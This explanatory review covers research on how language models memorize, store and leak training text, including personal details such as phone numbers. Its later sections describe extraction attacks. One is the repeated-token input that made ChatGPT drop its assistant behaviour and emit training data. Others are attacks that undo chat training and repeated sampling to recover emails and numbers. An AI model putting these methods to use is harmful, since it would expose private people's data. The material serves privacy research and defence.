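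Recitation therefore relies partly on general language ability, which would explain why better models recite more. It also needs some stored information, part of which is probably in a few low layers that differed more between the two models.

This account explains memorized prose better than memorized phone numbers. The model can predict a closing bracket from grammar, but it has to store the last four digits of Batkin's number. In passages without clear structure, the memorized tokens depended on more of the prompt, particularly its rarer tokens.

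Many different prompts can trigger the same memorized text, so suppressing it for one prompt may not be enough. Huang and colleagues tested methods for making GPT-Neo 125M forget 50-token continuations. One method, gradient ascent, trains a model to make a passage less likely. After this training, the model still reproduced 19 tokens on average from the original prompt. When the researchers tried prompts that started or stopped at slightly different points, the best of these recovered 35 tokens on average.

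### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information about its training examples a model can hold. They separate what a model knows about a particular example from what it could work out from general patterns. For an example $x$, the memorized information in bits is roughly

$$\log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

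where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. If the reference gives the last four digits of Batkin's number a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model gives them 1 in 10, the model has memorized about 10 bits. If both can calculate the answer to a sum, the model has memorized nothing by this measure, even if the sum was in its training data.

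To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. As the researchers added strings, the total amount that a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, that was about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete strings. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

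The number of bits a model can memorize per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.83 for small transformers, depending on how the line is fitted, while earlier work on facts found about two. The results are more consistent in showing that capacity grows roughly in proportion to model size.

The researchers then trained models on real text without duplicates. When the training set was small enough to fit within a model's capacity, the model memorized individual examples. Once the set exceeded that capacity, memorization fell and the model began to predict unseen text better. One explanation is that a model unable to store every example separately has to save space by learning what the examples have in common.

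Morris and colleagues found that a model trained on little data could continue every training passage from 32 tokens of context. With much more data, the success rate on training passages fell almost to the rate on unseen ones. They conclude that the remaining successes came from generalization, so an exact match does not by itself prove memorization.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up about seven terabytes, so it cannot have stored most of that text word for word. But we can conclude little from this about Batkin, because their experiments used deduplicated text and his listing appears forty times. A model can retain almost none of the passages that appear only once and still have room for his number.

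### When the secret is already in the input

Repetition can also have almost no effect, as a study of fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) found. In the OpenAI paper *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted *canaries*, made-up records with a secret code that the researchers later try to recover. They always trained the model to output the code, but left it visible in the input in some versions and masked it in others.

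To detect weak memorization, they hid the code at test time and ranked all 10,000 possible four-digit codes by the probability the model gave them. If the true code has rank $r$, its exposure is

$$\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

The maximum is 13.29, when the true code ranks first. Random ranking would give a median of about 1.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to classify bank customers' questions. With masked codes, median exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances. With visible codes, it stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the code from the input instead of memorizing it, and when the researchers put a different code in the input, the model always output the new one. Writing the code in a disguised form, such as a chain of fruit names, generally gave results between those for masked and visible codes.

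An auditor who planted only codes that were visible in the input could therefore conclude that a model memorizes almost nothing, even though it would memorize details missing from the input. A bank's records resemble the visible codes if the bank fine-tunes a model to repeat account numbers from customers' messages, but they resemble the masked codes if the model has to supply the numbers itself.

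Timing also mattered, but its effect depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. With a constant rate, masked codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came in the first fifth of training and 13.29 if they came in the last fifth. When the rate shrank during training, the early codes had the higher median, at 8.76 compared with 1.32 for the late ones. *Hubble*'s advice to place sensitive text early may therefore not apply to fine-tuning.

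Canaries also affected one another. Masked codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the training set mixed canaries with different numbers of appearances. If real records behave the same way, the risk to one bank customer depends partly on how often other customers' records appear.

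## Where memorized text is stored and how recitation begins

If a model can recite Michael Batkin's directory listing, its weights must hold the digits of his phone number in some form. The number might be stored in a small part of the network that does little else, which a developer could find and remove. Or it might be spread over many weights that the model also uses for other text, so that deleting it would damage the model's handling of that text. Researchers have tried to find out which by changing prompts, neurons, connections, weights and attention heads in open models, most of them small.

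### Rare words and the lower layers

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, the smallest model in the family that Carlini and colleagues tested. They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile and gave the model the first half of each. It reproduced the second half exactly for 442 passages, and for 12,422 others it got no more than the first ten tokens right.

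The researchers then replaced one prompt token at a time with a random one. On average, this disrupted the recited passages less than the others, but a single well-placed change could still end a recitation. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email" shortened the exact match from 50 tokens to 5, although "email" came about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. After such changes, the model usually wrote different but mostly sensible text.

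To find the weights involved, Stoehr and colleagues computed gradients, which measure how much the loss on a passage would change if each weight moved slightly. Recited passages had smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicted them well, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers. One attention head in the second of the model's twelve layers stood out. In the newsletter notice, it attended to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in that layer attended to punctuation and common words. Across the passages, this head's attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token was.

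Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a passage's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest. In Batkin's listing, the pieces of his surname would be an obvious part of such a signature. The attention pattern fits this idea, but the researchers did not observe the lookup itself.

They also tried to make the model forget 50 passages by training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This erased more of the recited text and changed other text less than training every weight did. Training a random 0.1% did not work. However, weights with large gradients are by definition the ones whose changes most affect the passage, so they would be good weights to edit even if the passage were stored elsewhere. When the researchers copied activations between original and altered prompts, the results pointed to other components.

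Evidence from the training process also points to the lower layers. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They broke down the effect of each weight update on a passage's loss:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the course of the update, and $u$ is one contribution to the update, such as the part from a single training passage. Training subtracts $u$ from the weights, so a positive cosine means the contribution makes the model better at predicting the passage, and a negative cosine means it erases some of what the model had learned about the passage.

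In Pythia 1B, recited passages with more than five copies in the training data had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates. The cosine was about 0.25 for recited passages with five copies or fewer, and about 0.18 for passages the model did not recite. Updates from other training text tended to work against the frequently copied passages, which could explain why the model needed to see them repeatedly. Those updates had little effect on the recited passages with fewer copies.

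The lower layers were most involved in both learning and forgetting. Eichin and colleagues could also remove memorization from the finished model by changing a small set of weights, mostly in lower attention and MLP layers, that had been influential early in training. They analyzed only 32 passages of each kind and simulated updates at saved checkpoints because the original updates were not available.

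### Deleting the neurons behind one passage

A method for finding the neurons that store a memorized passage is hard to check, because nobody knows where training put the passage. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a fresh copy of a model to recite it, changing only the output vectors of a random 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons. They then tested whether five localization methods could find those neurons.

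Hard Concrete, the best method overall, learns which neurons it can switch off while the model keeps reciting. When allowed to select 0.5% of the neurons, it found 82% of the altered ones in Pythia 6.9B and 68% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. So the method can find information that is confined to a few neurons, but ordinary training does not confine information that way.

The researchers therefore ran a second test on passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training. They set the selected neurons to zero in every layer except the lowest and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly, both in the target passage and in other memorized passages. These are the results for Pythia 6.9B, where integrated gradients is a method that scores each neuron separately:

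| Neurons removed from each layer | Change in accuracy on the target, percentage points | Change on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, chosen by Hard Concrete | −29.2 | −3.8 |
| 0.5%, chosen by Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| 0.5%, chosen by integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| 0.5%, chosen at random | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The selected neurons clearly mattered more to the target than to other passages, but no method erased the target without harming others. The harm was often greatest for related text. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons behind one mailing address also made the model worse at reciting other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the methods select too many neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

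The study also compared removing neurons from many layers with removing the same number from a single layer. Spreading the removals erased much more of the target, so the information was distributed across layers. The exception was a layer near the bottom of the network, where removals damaged the recitation of every passage. The study covered only MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how much of a passage the attention heads store.

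### Starting a recitation and continuing it

The components that start a recitation may differ from those that continue it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) tested this in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, using GPT-Neo 125M and 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could recite. They shortened each prompt until the model's output diverged from the memorized text, which showed where one more token would keep the model reciting.

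The researchers then searched for circuits, the smallest sets of connections between components that account for at least 85% of an effect. To find the circuit that starts a recitation, they used prompts such as a biography that reads "is a South Korean fencer". The training text continues with a full stop, but the model gave "who" a higher probability. They paired this prompt with a similar sentence about a sprinter, which the model had not memorized but did follow with a full stop. Copying activity from the sprinter prompt through 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, was enough to shift the model towards the full stop, the memorized token.

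To study how recitation continues, researchers gave the model the same opening followed by either the next memorized word or the word the model preferred. One memorized biography continues "is a Pakistani field hockey", but the model preferred "politician" after "Pakistani". Copying activity from the "politician" version into the "field" version through only 14 connections could stop the model from predicting "hockey".

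The 141-connection circuit also worked on continuation. Disrupting it reduced how often the model's top choice was the memorized token from 97% to 12%. The 14-connection circuit produced only about 40% of the full effect on starting recitation. The researchers could also use either circuit to block recitation of other kinds of text. On GitHub code, this lowered the share of memorized tokens from 78% to about 10%, but using the circuits to restore recitation raised the share only to between 11% and 13%.

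Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger circuit controls when recitation begins, while the text is stored more widely. However, their experiments are weak evidence for a trigger. The model had not memorized the sprinter sentence, so the activity copied from it cannot contain a memory of the fencer's biography. It may carry only a preference for a full stop. Similarly, any set of connections that passes on the latest word would keep the model from producing "hockey" if it carried "politician" instead of "field". This would also explain why the circuits can interrupt all kinds of recitation but can hardly start any.

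The researchers were sceptical of the 14-connection result. Both circuits failed when the researchers replaced activity with zeros or averages instead of activity from a matched prompt, though such replacements can put a network into an unnatural state. In the reverse version of the starting experiment, the circuits needed 6% to 17% of all connections, too many for the researchers to consider them reliable.

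### Weights that few passages use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for what memorized passages have in common instead of searching for one passage at a time. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction.

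For a single memorized passage, curvature is high in a few directions, because a small change to the weights along them can break the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose moving the weights in one direction raises the loss by 100 units on one passage and has no effect on 9,999 others, so the average rise is 0.01. Moving them in a direction that supports grammar might raise the loss by only 1 unit, but on every passage, so the average rise is a hundred times higher. Directions that serve general abilities should therefore have higher average curvature than directions that serve single passages.

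Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, and recorded the vectors $a$ entering each MLP weight matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output. From these they calculated two averages:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

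The main directions of $A$, written $v_j$, have strengths $\mu_j$, and the main directions of $G$, written $u_i$, have strengths $\lambda_i$. Together they divide a weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top W v_j)\,u_i v_j^\top$$

The estimated curvature of each piece is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept:

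| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations, down from 99.9% of each. With a rival method, which needs examples of memorized text to train on, the results were nearly as good on the training passages, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. This is good evidence that different memorized passages all depend on weights with low average curvature, even if each passage depends on different ones. The edit also increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary text.

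Some of the contrast in the table may come from how the tasks are scored. An exact recitation of 48 tokens fails if one token is wrong. If an edit left the model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, it would complete only about 9% of the passages, but it would still get a one-token answer right 95% of the time. The researchers also counted continuations that were at least 75% similar to the original, and the edited model produced these for only 8.8% of the training passages. The edit therefore usually changed much more than a word or two, although one early mistake can lead the model away from the rest of a passage.

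In one arithmetic problem, about flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original model but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized many sums, or exact calculation may need specialized weights that the model rarely uses for other text. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right, so low curvature alone does not show that a weight stores memorized data.

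The researchers do not claim that the edit erases the memorized text, which they expect could return after further training. Slightly shifting the prompts raised the average exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The method can calculate curvature without a list of memorized passages, but the researchers used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

### Attention heads in different models

Most of this evidence comes from studies that each examined one model family. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families with public training data, including Pythia, three generations of OLMo, and StarCoder, which is trained on code. The largest model had 32 billion parameters.

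For some of the memorized passages, they replaced each attention head's output in turn with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and checked how much the recitation changed. They then compared the most important 20% of heads for different passages. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 11%, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

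The average overlap was between 58% and 97% for passages of the same kind, such as two pieces of code, and was generally higher in larger models. Between different kinds of text, it was mostly between 14% and 29%. In OLMo-3 32B, 1.4% of heads were among the most important for every kind of text, but in Pythia 12B and the two larger StarCoder models, no head was. Models in the same family had important heads in similar layers, whatever their size, but these layers differed between families. The researchers mapped the shared heads in two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo-2 13B. Most were in the early-middle layers, but OLMo-2 had more in later layers than Pythia did.

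Chen and colleagues suggest that the few heads shared by all kinds of text may serve memorization itself. But they compared only memorized passages, so the same heads might be just as important for text the model has not memorized. The paper's formula also gives a higher score to heads whose removal changes less, the opposite of how they describe it. If this is more than a misprint, the rankings are reversed.

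In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer. Attention departed from its normal pattern in the early layers and partly recovered in later ones, but it recovered less for memorized passages than for others. This seems to contradict Stoehr and colleagues' finding that recited passages are harder to disrupt, but the experiments differ. Stoehr and colleagues replaced one token and left the other 49 intact, whereas Chen and colleagues added noise to every token and compared attention patterns, not the output text.

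Removing many heads at once gives stronger evidence that recitation doesn't depend on a few of them. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained an on-off switch for each head to switch off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. In Pythia 2.8B, this removed 396 of 1,024 heads. The model could then recite 2,875 of the 20,000 passages it had recited before (counting 32-token continuations), while its perplexity on the Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32. Removing 396 random heads reduced recitation to 4,326 passages but raised perplexity to 18.3.

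The researchers also chose heads using a different test, predicting the last word of a passage. Removing the 249 heads chosen this way reduced recitation to 6,995 passages. They conclude that memorization is distributed across the attention heads, because removing different sets suppresses it. The argument would be weaker if the two sets shared most of their heads.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also found that heads focused more sharply on single tokens in memorized passages, and more often focused on the same token. In Pythia 2.8B, the gap between the scores of the model's top two choices was also larger, averaging 8.79 on memorized passages and 2.01 on others. After softmax, a gap of 8.79 makes the top choice about 6,600 times as likely as the next one, compared with about 7 times for a gap of 2.01. Removing heads reduced the gap on memorized passages to 3.60. The study does not show that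 sharper attention causes the larger gap, and easily predicted text might produce the same pattern without being memorized.

### From a prompt to a recited phone number

Suppose a user enters Batkin's listing up to "For appointments, call". In the lower layers, attention heads and MLP layers combine information from the prompt. The gradients in GPT-Neo and the training analysis of Pythia provide fairly good evidence that these layers are especially important. The evidence that an attention head collects rare tokens, such as the pieces of "Batkin", comes from one small model.

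The model must then use the combined information to retrieve whatever its weights hold about this listing. This step is the least understood. It is plausible that the model matches the signature of rare words to a stored passage, but these studies do not show this happening. The relevant weights may be in both MLP layers and attention heads.

Chen and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers with the logit lens and found that the next token's probability rises gradually, then sharply near the final layers. Memorized tokens reached higher probabilities, but other tokens followed the same curve, so the rise seems to be part of ordinary text generation. But Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation by changing weights in layers 23 to 25 of 32, which shows that later layers help produce the memorized text rather than only pass along a finished answer.

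Once the model outputs "555", those digits become part of its input, and it predicts the next token from the longer text. Language models generate all text this way, so reciting needs no separate mechanism. Each correct token makes the passage easier to recognise, which may be why continuing a recitation seems easier than starting one. Some later tokens also follow from grammar, as Huang and colleagues found, but the last four digits of Batkin's number must come from the weights.

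### Dedicated and distributed storage

None of these experiments suggests that a model stores Batkin's listing in one place, in weights used for nothing else. The best localization method also harmed other memorized passages, and removing neurons across many layers worked better than removing them from one. The results on attention heads support the same conclusion, but with less certainty.

But storage is not spread evenly across the network either. Removing a particular 0.5% of neurons in each layer can make a model mispredict more than half of a passage, while removing random neurons has almost no effect. The explanation that best fits both findings is that each passage depends on a small share of the weights in each of many layers, that related passages share some of these weights, and that the model recites them using the same mechanisms it uses for all text. Even the 0.1% of weights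 that Stoehr and colleagues trained amounts to tens of thousands of weights in a very small model.

This makes it hard to remove a single passage after training, although Merullo and colleagues were able to suppress many passages at once. Some training methods instead try to direct memorized text into neurons reserved for it, which would store it more separately than usual.

### Reciting a passage and recalling a fact

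A model can also give Batkin's number as the answer to a question, without repeating the wording of the listing. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, a model recalled a fact by gathering associations at the last token of a name and selecting one in later layers. Recitation follows a similar order, with lower layers processing the prompt and later layers raising the probability of the next token. But recitation can draw on clues anywhere in the passage, and it has to reproduce a particular sequence of words. Chang and colleagues treat recitation and factual recall as different because a model that knows a fact can express it in many ways.

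The curvature results suggest that factual recall and recitation differ by degree. Factual recall declined less than recitation, and the loss depended on the kind of fact. Accuracy on questions about the largest city in a country barely changed, while accuracy on questions about who runs a company fell by 78% of its original level. Merullo and colleagues attribute this difference to how common the facts are in training text, although their frequency ranking comes from an earlier OLMo model and is only an indirect measure. The model may recall a well-known fact using weights that it also uses for much other text, whereas recalling a rare one may depend on narrow directions like those behind a recited passage.

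A dentist's phone number is closer to the rare end. An edit that stops a model from reciting Batkin's listing might therefore make it worse at answering a direct question about his number, though the researchers did not test personal details. Their edited model still answered questions well when the source text was in the prompt, so a model edited this way could probably still repeat the number from a directory page that a user or search tool supplied.

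## How training data is extracted from models

Someone trying to get Michael Batkin's phone number from a chatbot usually can't inspect the model's weights and may not know how his listing is worded. They can only collect the model's output and work out which parts came from the training data. Extraction studies do the same on a large scale.

### Generating, ranking and checking

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues set the pattern for later work with an attack on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from public web pages. They generated 600,000 samples, ranked them by how likely they were to be memorized, and checked some of the top-ranked ones.

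Ranking is necessary because nearly everything a model writes is new text. A simple way to rank samples is by perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a passage well:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to each of the $n$ tokens. But GPT-2 also gave low perplexity to text that anyone could predict, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one sentence repeated many times. The researchers therefore compared its perplexity with a second measure of predictability, such as how much a file-compression program could shrink the text. Such a program can shrink a repeated sentence far more than the digits of a phone number. If GPT-2 still predicts those digits well, they were probably in its training data.

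The researchers searched the web for text matching 1,800 high-ranking samples, and OpenAI compared the samples with the training data. Together they confirmed 604 distinct memorized examples. With the best combination of generating and ranking methods, 67% of the samples were memorized. Of the 604, 46 contained people's names in text other than news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. One person had published contact details for a software project, and GPT-2 reproduced them in a different context. Some of the other memorized text had since disappeared from the web.

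A language model can memorize some passages with little effect on its average loss. If it memorized one passage in a thousand so well that its loss there fell to zero, its average loss would fall by only about 0.1%. Many people had expected models like GPT-2 to leak very little because GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, but a gap that small doesn't rule out memorized passages.

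Some of the extracted text appeared on only one page, including an 87-character random string that was repeated ten times there and that GPT-2 reproduced. OpenAI went through the data about 12 times during training, so the model processed the string roughly 120 times. The number of web pages that mention a person can therefore be much lower than the number of times a model has processed their details.

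### Open models and ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues automated the checking by building a searchable index of the training data. They counted text as extracted if it matched the data for at least 50 tokens in a row. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models, and between 0.16% and 1.44% of those tokens belonged to such matches. Each model produced about 365,000 to 2.9 million different matching 50-token sequences. For GPT-J, generating 500 times as much text raised the count from about 590,000 to over 30 million, so the amount extracted depends heavily on how much text researchers generate.

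The attack recovered 35% of the passages that GPT-J was known to complete when given their original openings, even though the attack did not use those openings. It also recovered other passages that the standard test had missed.

Nasr and colleagues could not search the training data of models whose developers keep it secret, so they looked for the models' output in nine terabytes of public web text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT in 2023, at first looked much safer than the open models. When the researchers adapted the earlier attack to it, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced were part of a match. They then found an unusual kind of input that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and write ordinary web text, which led it to emit training data 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

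To see how much of this was personal, the researchers labelled 15,000 outputs for details such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and searched for these in the web text. They found memorized personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% contained details that appeared in the web text. A real detail missing from the web text would count as invented, and a lot was missing. In a separate check of 494 outputs, the researchers found matches for 150 by searching the web by hand, but for only 70 in the web text.

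These percentages describe output produced under attack, not the odds that an ordinary answer contains someone's details. They also do not count people, because the labels included web addresses and social media handles. Elsewhere, the paper mentions "dozens of individuals".

Ordinary prompting extracted much less. The researchers took 1,000 passages that GPT-3.5 Turbo had already leaked and gave it the text leading up to the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation completed 75%. Chat training apparently made the passages harder to extract but did not remove them, so a developer who tests only the finished chatbot could badly underestimate what it has memorized.

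Memorized text can also appear when nobody is trying to extract it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found a memorized example among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw 90 days before publishing, and the attack did not work on any other production model they tried. But the conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo a model's chat training. These attacks recovered thousands of training examples from production models, including ChatGPT. None of these figures is a rate for the leading models of late 2026, which are several generations newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

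### Why repetition can derail a model

The 2023 attack relied on long runs of a single repeated token. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the failure to how models process the start of a text. In many models, later positions give the first token a large share of their attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink and think it lets attention heads direct excess attention somewhere harmless.

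In Llama 2 7B, the first attention layer seems to identify the first token indirectly. Its heads attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. Because attention only reaches backwards, the first token can attend only to itself, which leaves a distinctive pattern in its vector. A few neurons in an early MLP layer respond to this pattern by making the vector very long, which attracts attention in later layers. A token deep in a run of identical tokens has almost no different tokens to attend to, so its vector gets the same pattern. The model then treats many positions in the middle of the text as if each were the beginning.

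Setting those neurons to zero greatly reduced the abnormal vector lengths in several Llama and Mistral models. The researchers also wrote a patch that holds a neuron at its normal value. The patch stopped the failure in their examples and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points. Blocking repeated words would be a weaker defence, because other inputs can activate the same neurons.

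This explains why the model stops following its instructions, but not why it then recites training data. Nasr and colleagues suggested that repetition acts like the marker that separates documents during training, so the model starts writing a new document. Yona and colleagues leave the question open. In their example from Pythia 12B, the model paraphrased a web page about 3D printing instead of reciting it. Nasr and colleagues also saw an early Llama model fail under repetition without producing any training data.

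### Whole books

A match of 50 tokens doesn't show whether a model can reproduce a long document. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used 200 books to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few completely, including the first Harry Potter book, which it could reproduce almost word for word from the opening words.

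The Understanding AI newsletter article *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* covers an earlier version of the study, which tested five models on 50-token excerpts. Luo and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Ahmed Ahmed and others extracted large parts of copyrighted books almost verbatim from production models, despite the models' safeguards.

An average over 200 books would hide the few that a model has memorized completely, just as GPT-2's average loss hid its worst cases. The result for books is weaker evidence about private documents, because a famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, while most private letters that reach a training set probably appear once.

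### Small chances over many attempts

Since a chatbot's answers vary, one failed attempt doesn't show that a passage is safe. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 90%. Its chance of producing the whole passage in one attempt is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

A single test would almost certainly miss it. But by the formula that Hayes and colleagues use for repeated attempts, someone who tries 135 times has an even chance of getting the passage at least once, and 446 attempts raise the chance to 90%. The same calculation for other starting chances gives:

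| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 |

Greedy decoding recovered 3.07% of the Enron emails from Pythia 12B, while unlimited sampling recovered up to 16.07%, a wider gap than in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The choice of test can change which of two models looks safer. Greedy decoding recovered more from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but repeated sampling recovered more from GPT-Neo.

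Limiting how many queries each user can make helps prevent extraction. Hayes and colleagues found almost no emails that an attacker could be nearly certain of recovering from Pythia 2.8B with fewer than ten attempts per email. But such a limit doesn't cap the total number of queries from all users. If 100,000 people ask a question and each answer has a 0.01% chance of including Batkin's number, about ten of them will receive it.

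Repeated attempts are less useful to an attacker who can't recognise the right output. A model that has stored nothing about the last four digits of Batkin's number might give every possible ending the same 0.01% chance. In 23,025 attempts, it would have a 90% chance of producing the right ending, but it would also produce about 90% of the wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check phone and credit card numbers by other means. For short details like these, finding the right answer among thousands of attempts is evidence of memorization only if it appears more often than chance would predict.

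### Extraction from diffusion models

Luo and colleagues used this repeated-attempts measure to compare diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens, with ordinary left-to-right models. They trained one of each kind with 1.1 billion parameters on the same data, then fine-tuned both on Enron emails. They also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model. Each test gave the model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The table shows how many of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers each model had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 attempts:

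| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, 1.1B | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B, all tokens at once | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B, one token per step | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA-8B, all tokens at once | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B, one token per step | 179 | 23 |

A diffusion model that fills in a whole phone number at once must choose each digit without knowing the others. If it fills in one digit at a time, each correct digit helps it predict the next, as in ordinary recitation.

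The matched models differ clearly in how many email addresses they leaked, but they leaked too few phone numbers for a useful comparison. LLaDA-8B leaked more phone numbers than the small left-to-right model, so the diffusion method alone does not prevent leaks. The test may also make diffusion models look safer than they are, because it supplies only the text before the missing detail. Diffusion models can also use the text after it, so an attacker who knew that text might recover more.

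### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Batkin might also want to know whether a developer trained a model on his listing, even if the model never recites it. A *membership inference* test estimates this from the model's behaviour. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and treats a low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. But a model also has a low loss on common phrases, even if it never saw the document that contains them.

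Stronger tests use reference models, which researchers train themselves, some with the text and some without it. One of the strongest, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, compares how well the two groups explain the loss $\ell$ of the model under test:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with the text})}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without the text})}$$

A ratio of 1 gives no information, and a high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data. If reference models trained on Batkin's listing typically have a loss of 2.0 on it and those trained without it have a loss of 2.4, a loss of 2.05 in the model being tested suggests that it was trained on the listing.

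Training many reference models takes a lot of compute, so most studies of large language models used simpler tests. Some reported AUROC scores of around 0.8, but they used older texts as members and texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members. A test could therefore score well by using newer events and vocabulary to tell the two groups apart, without measuring anything about the model. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the tests often did barely better than guessing.

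Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the simpler tests were failing because they lacked reference models. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. When the models trained on the data once, with the amount of data matched to model size, LiRA beat guessing, but its highest AUROC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model scored 0.553.

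Repeated training made it easier to detect whether a text was in the training data. For a model with 140 million parameters, the detection score rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Larger models were also more vulnerable when trained on the same amount of data. A low score for a model trained once on a huge collection therefore doesn't predict the score for a model that a small company fine-tunes repeatedly on its customers' records.

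The risk also varied between texts. Longer texts and those used late in training were generally easier to identify. For many others, the result was close to chance and could change with the random order of the training data.

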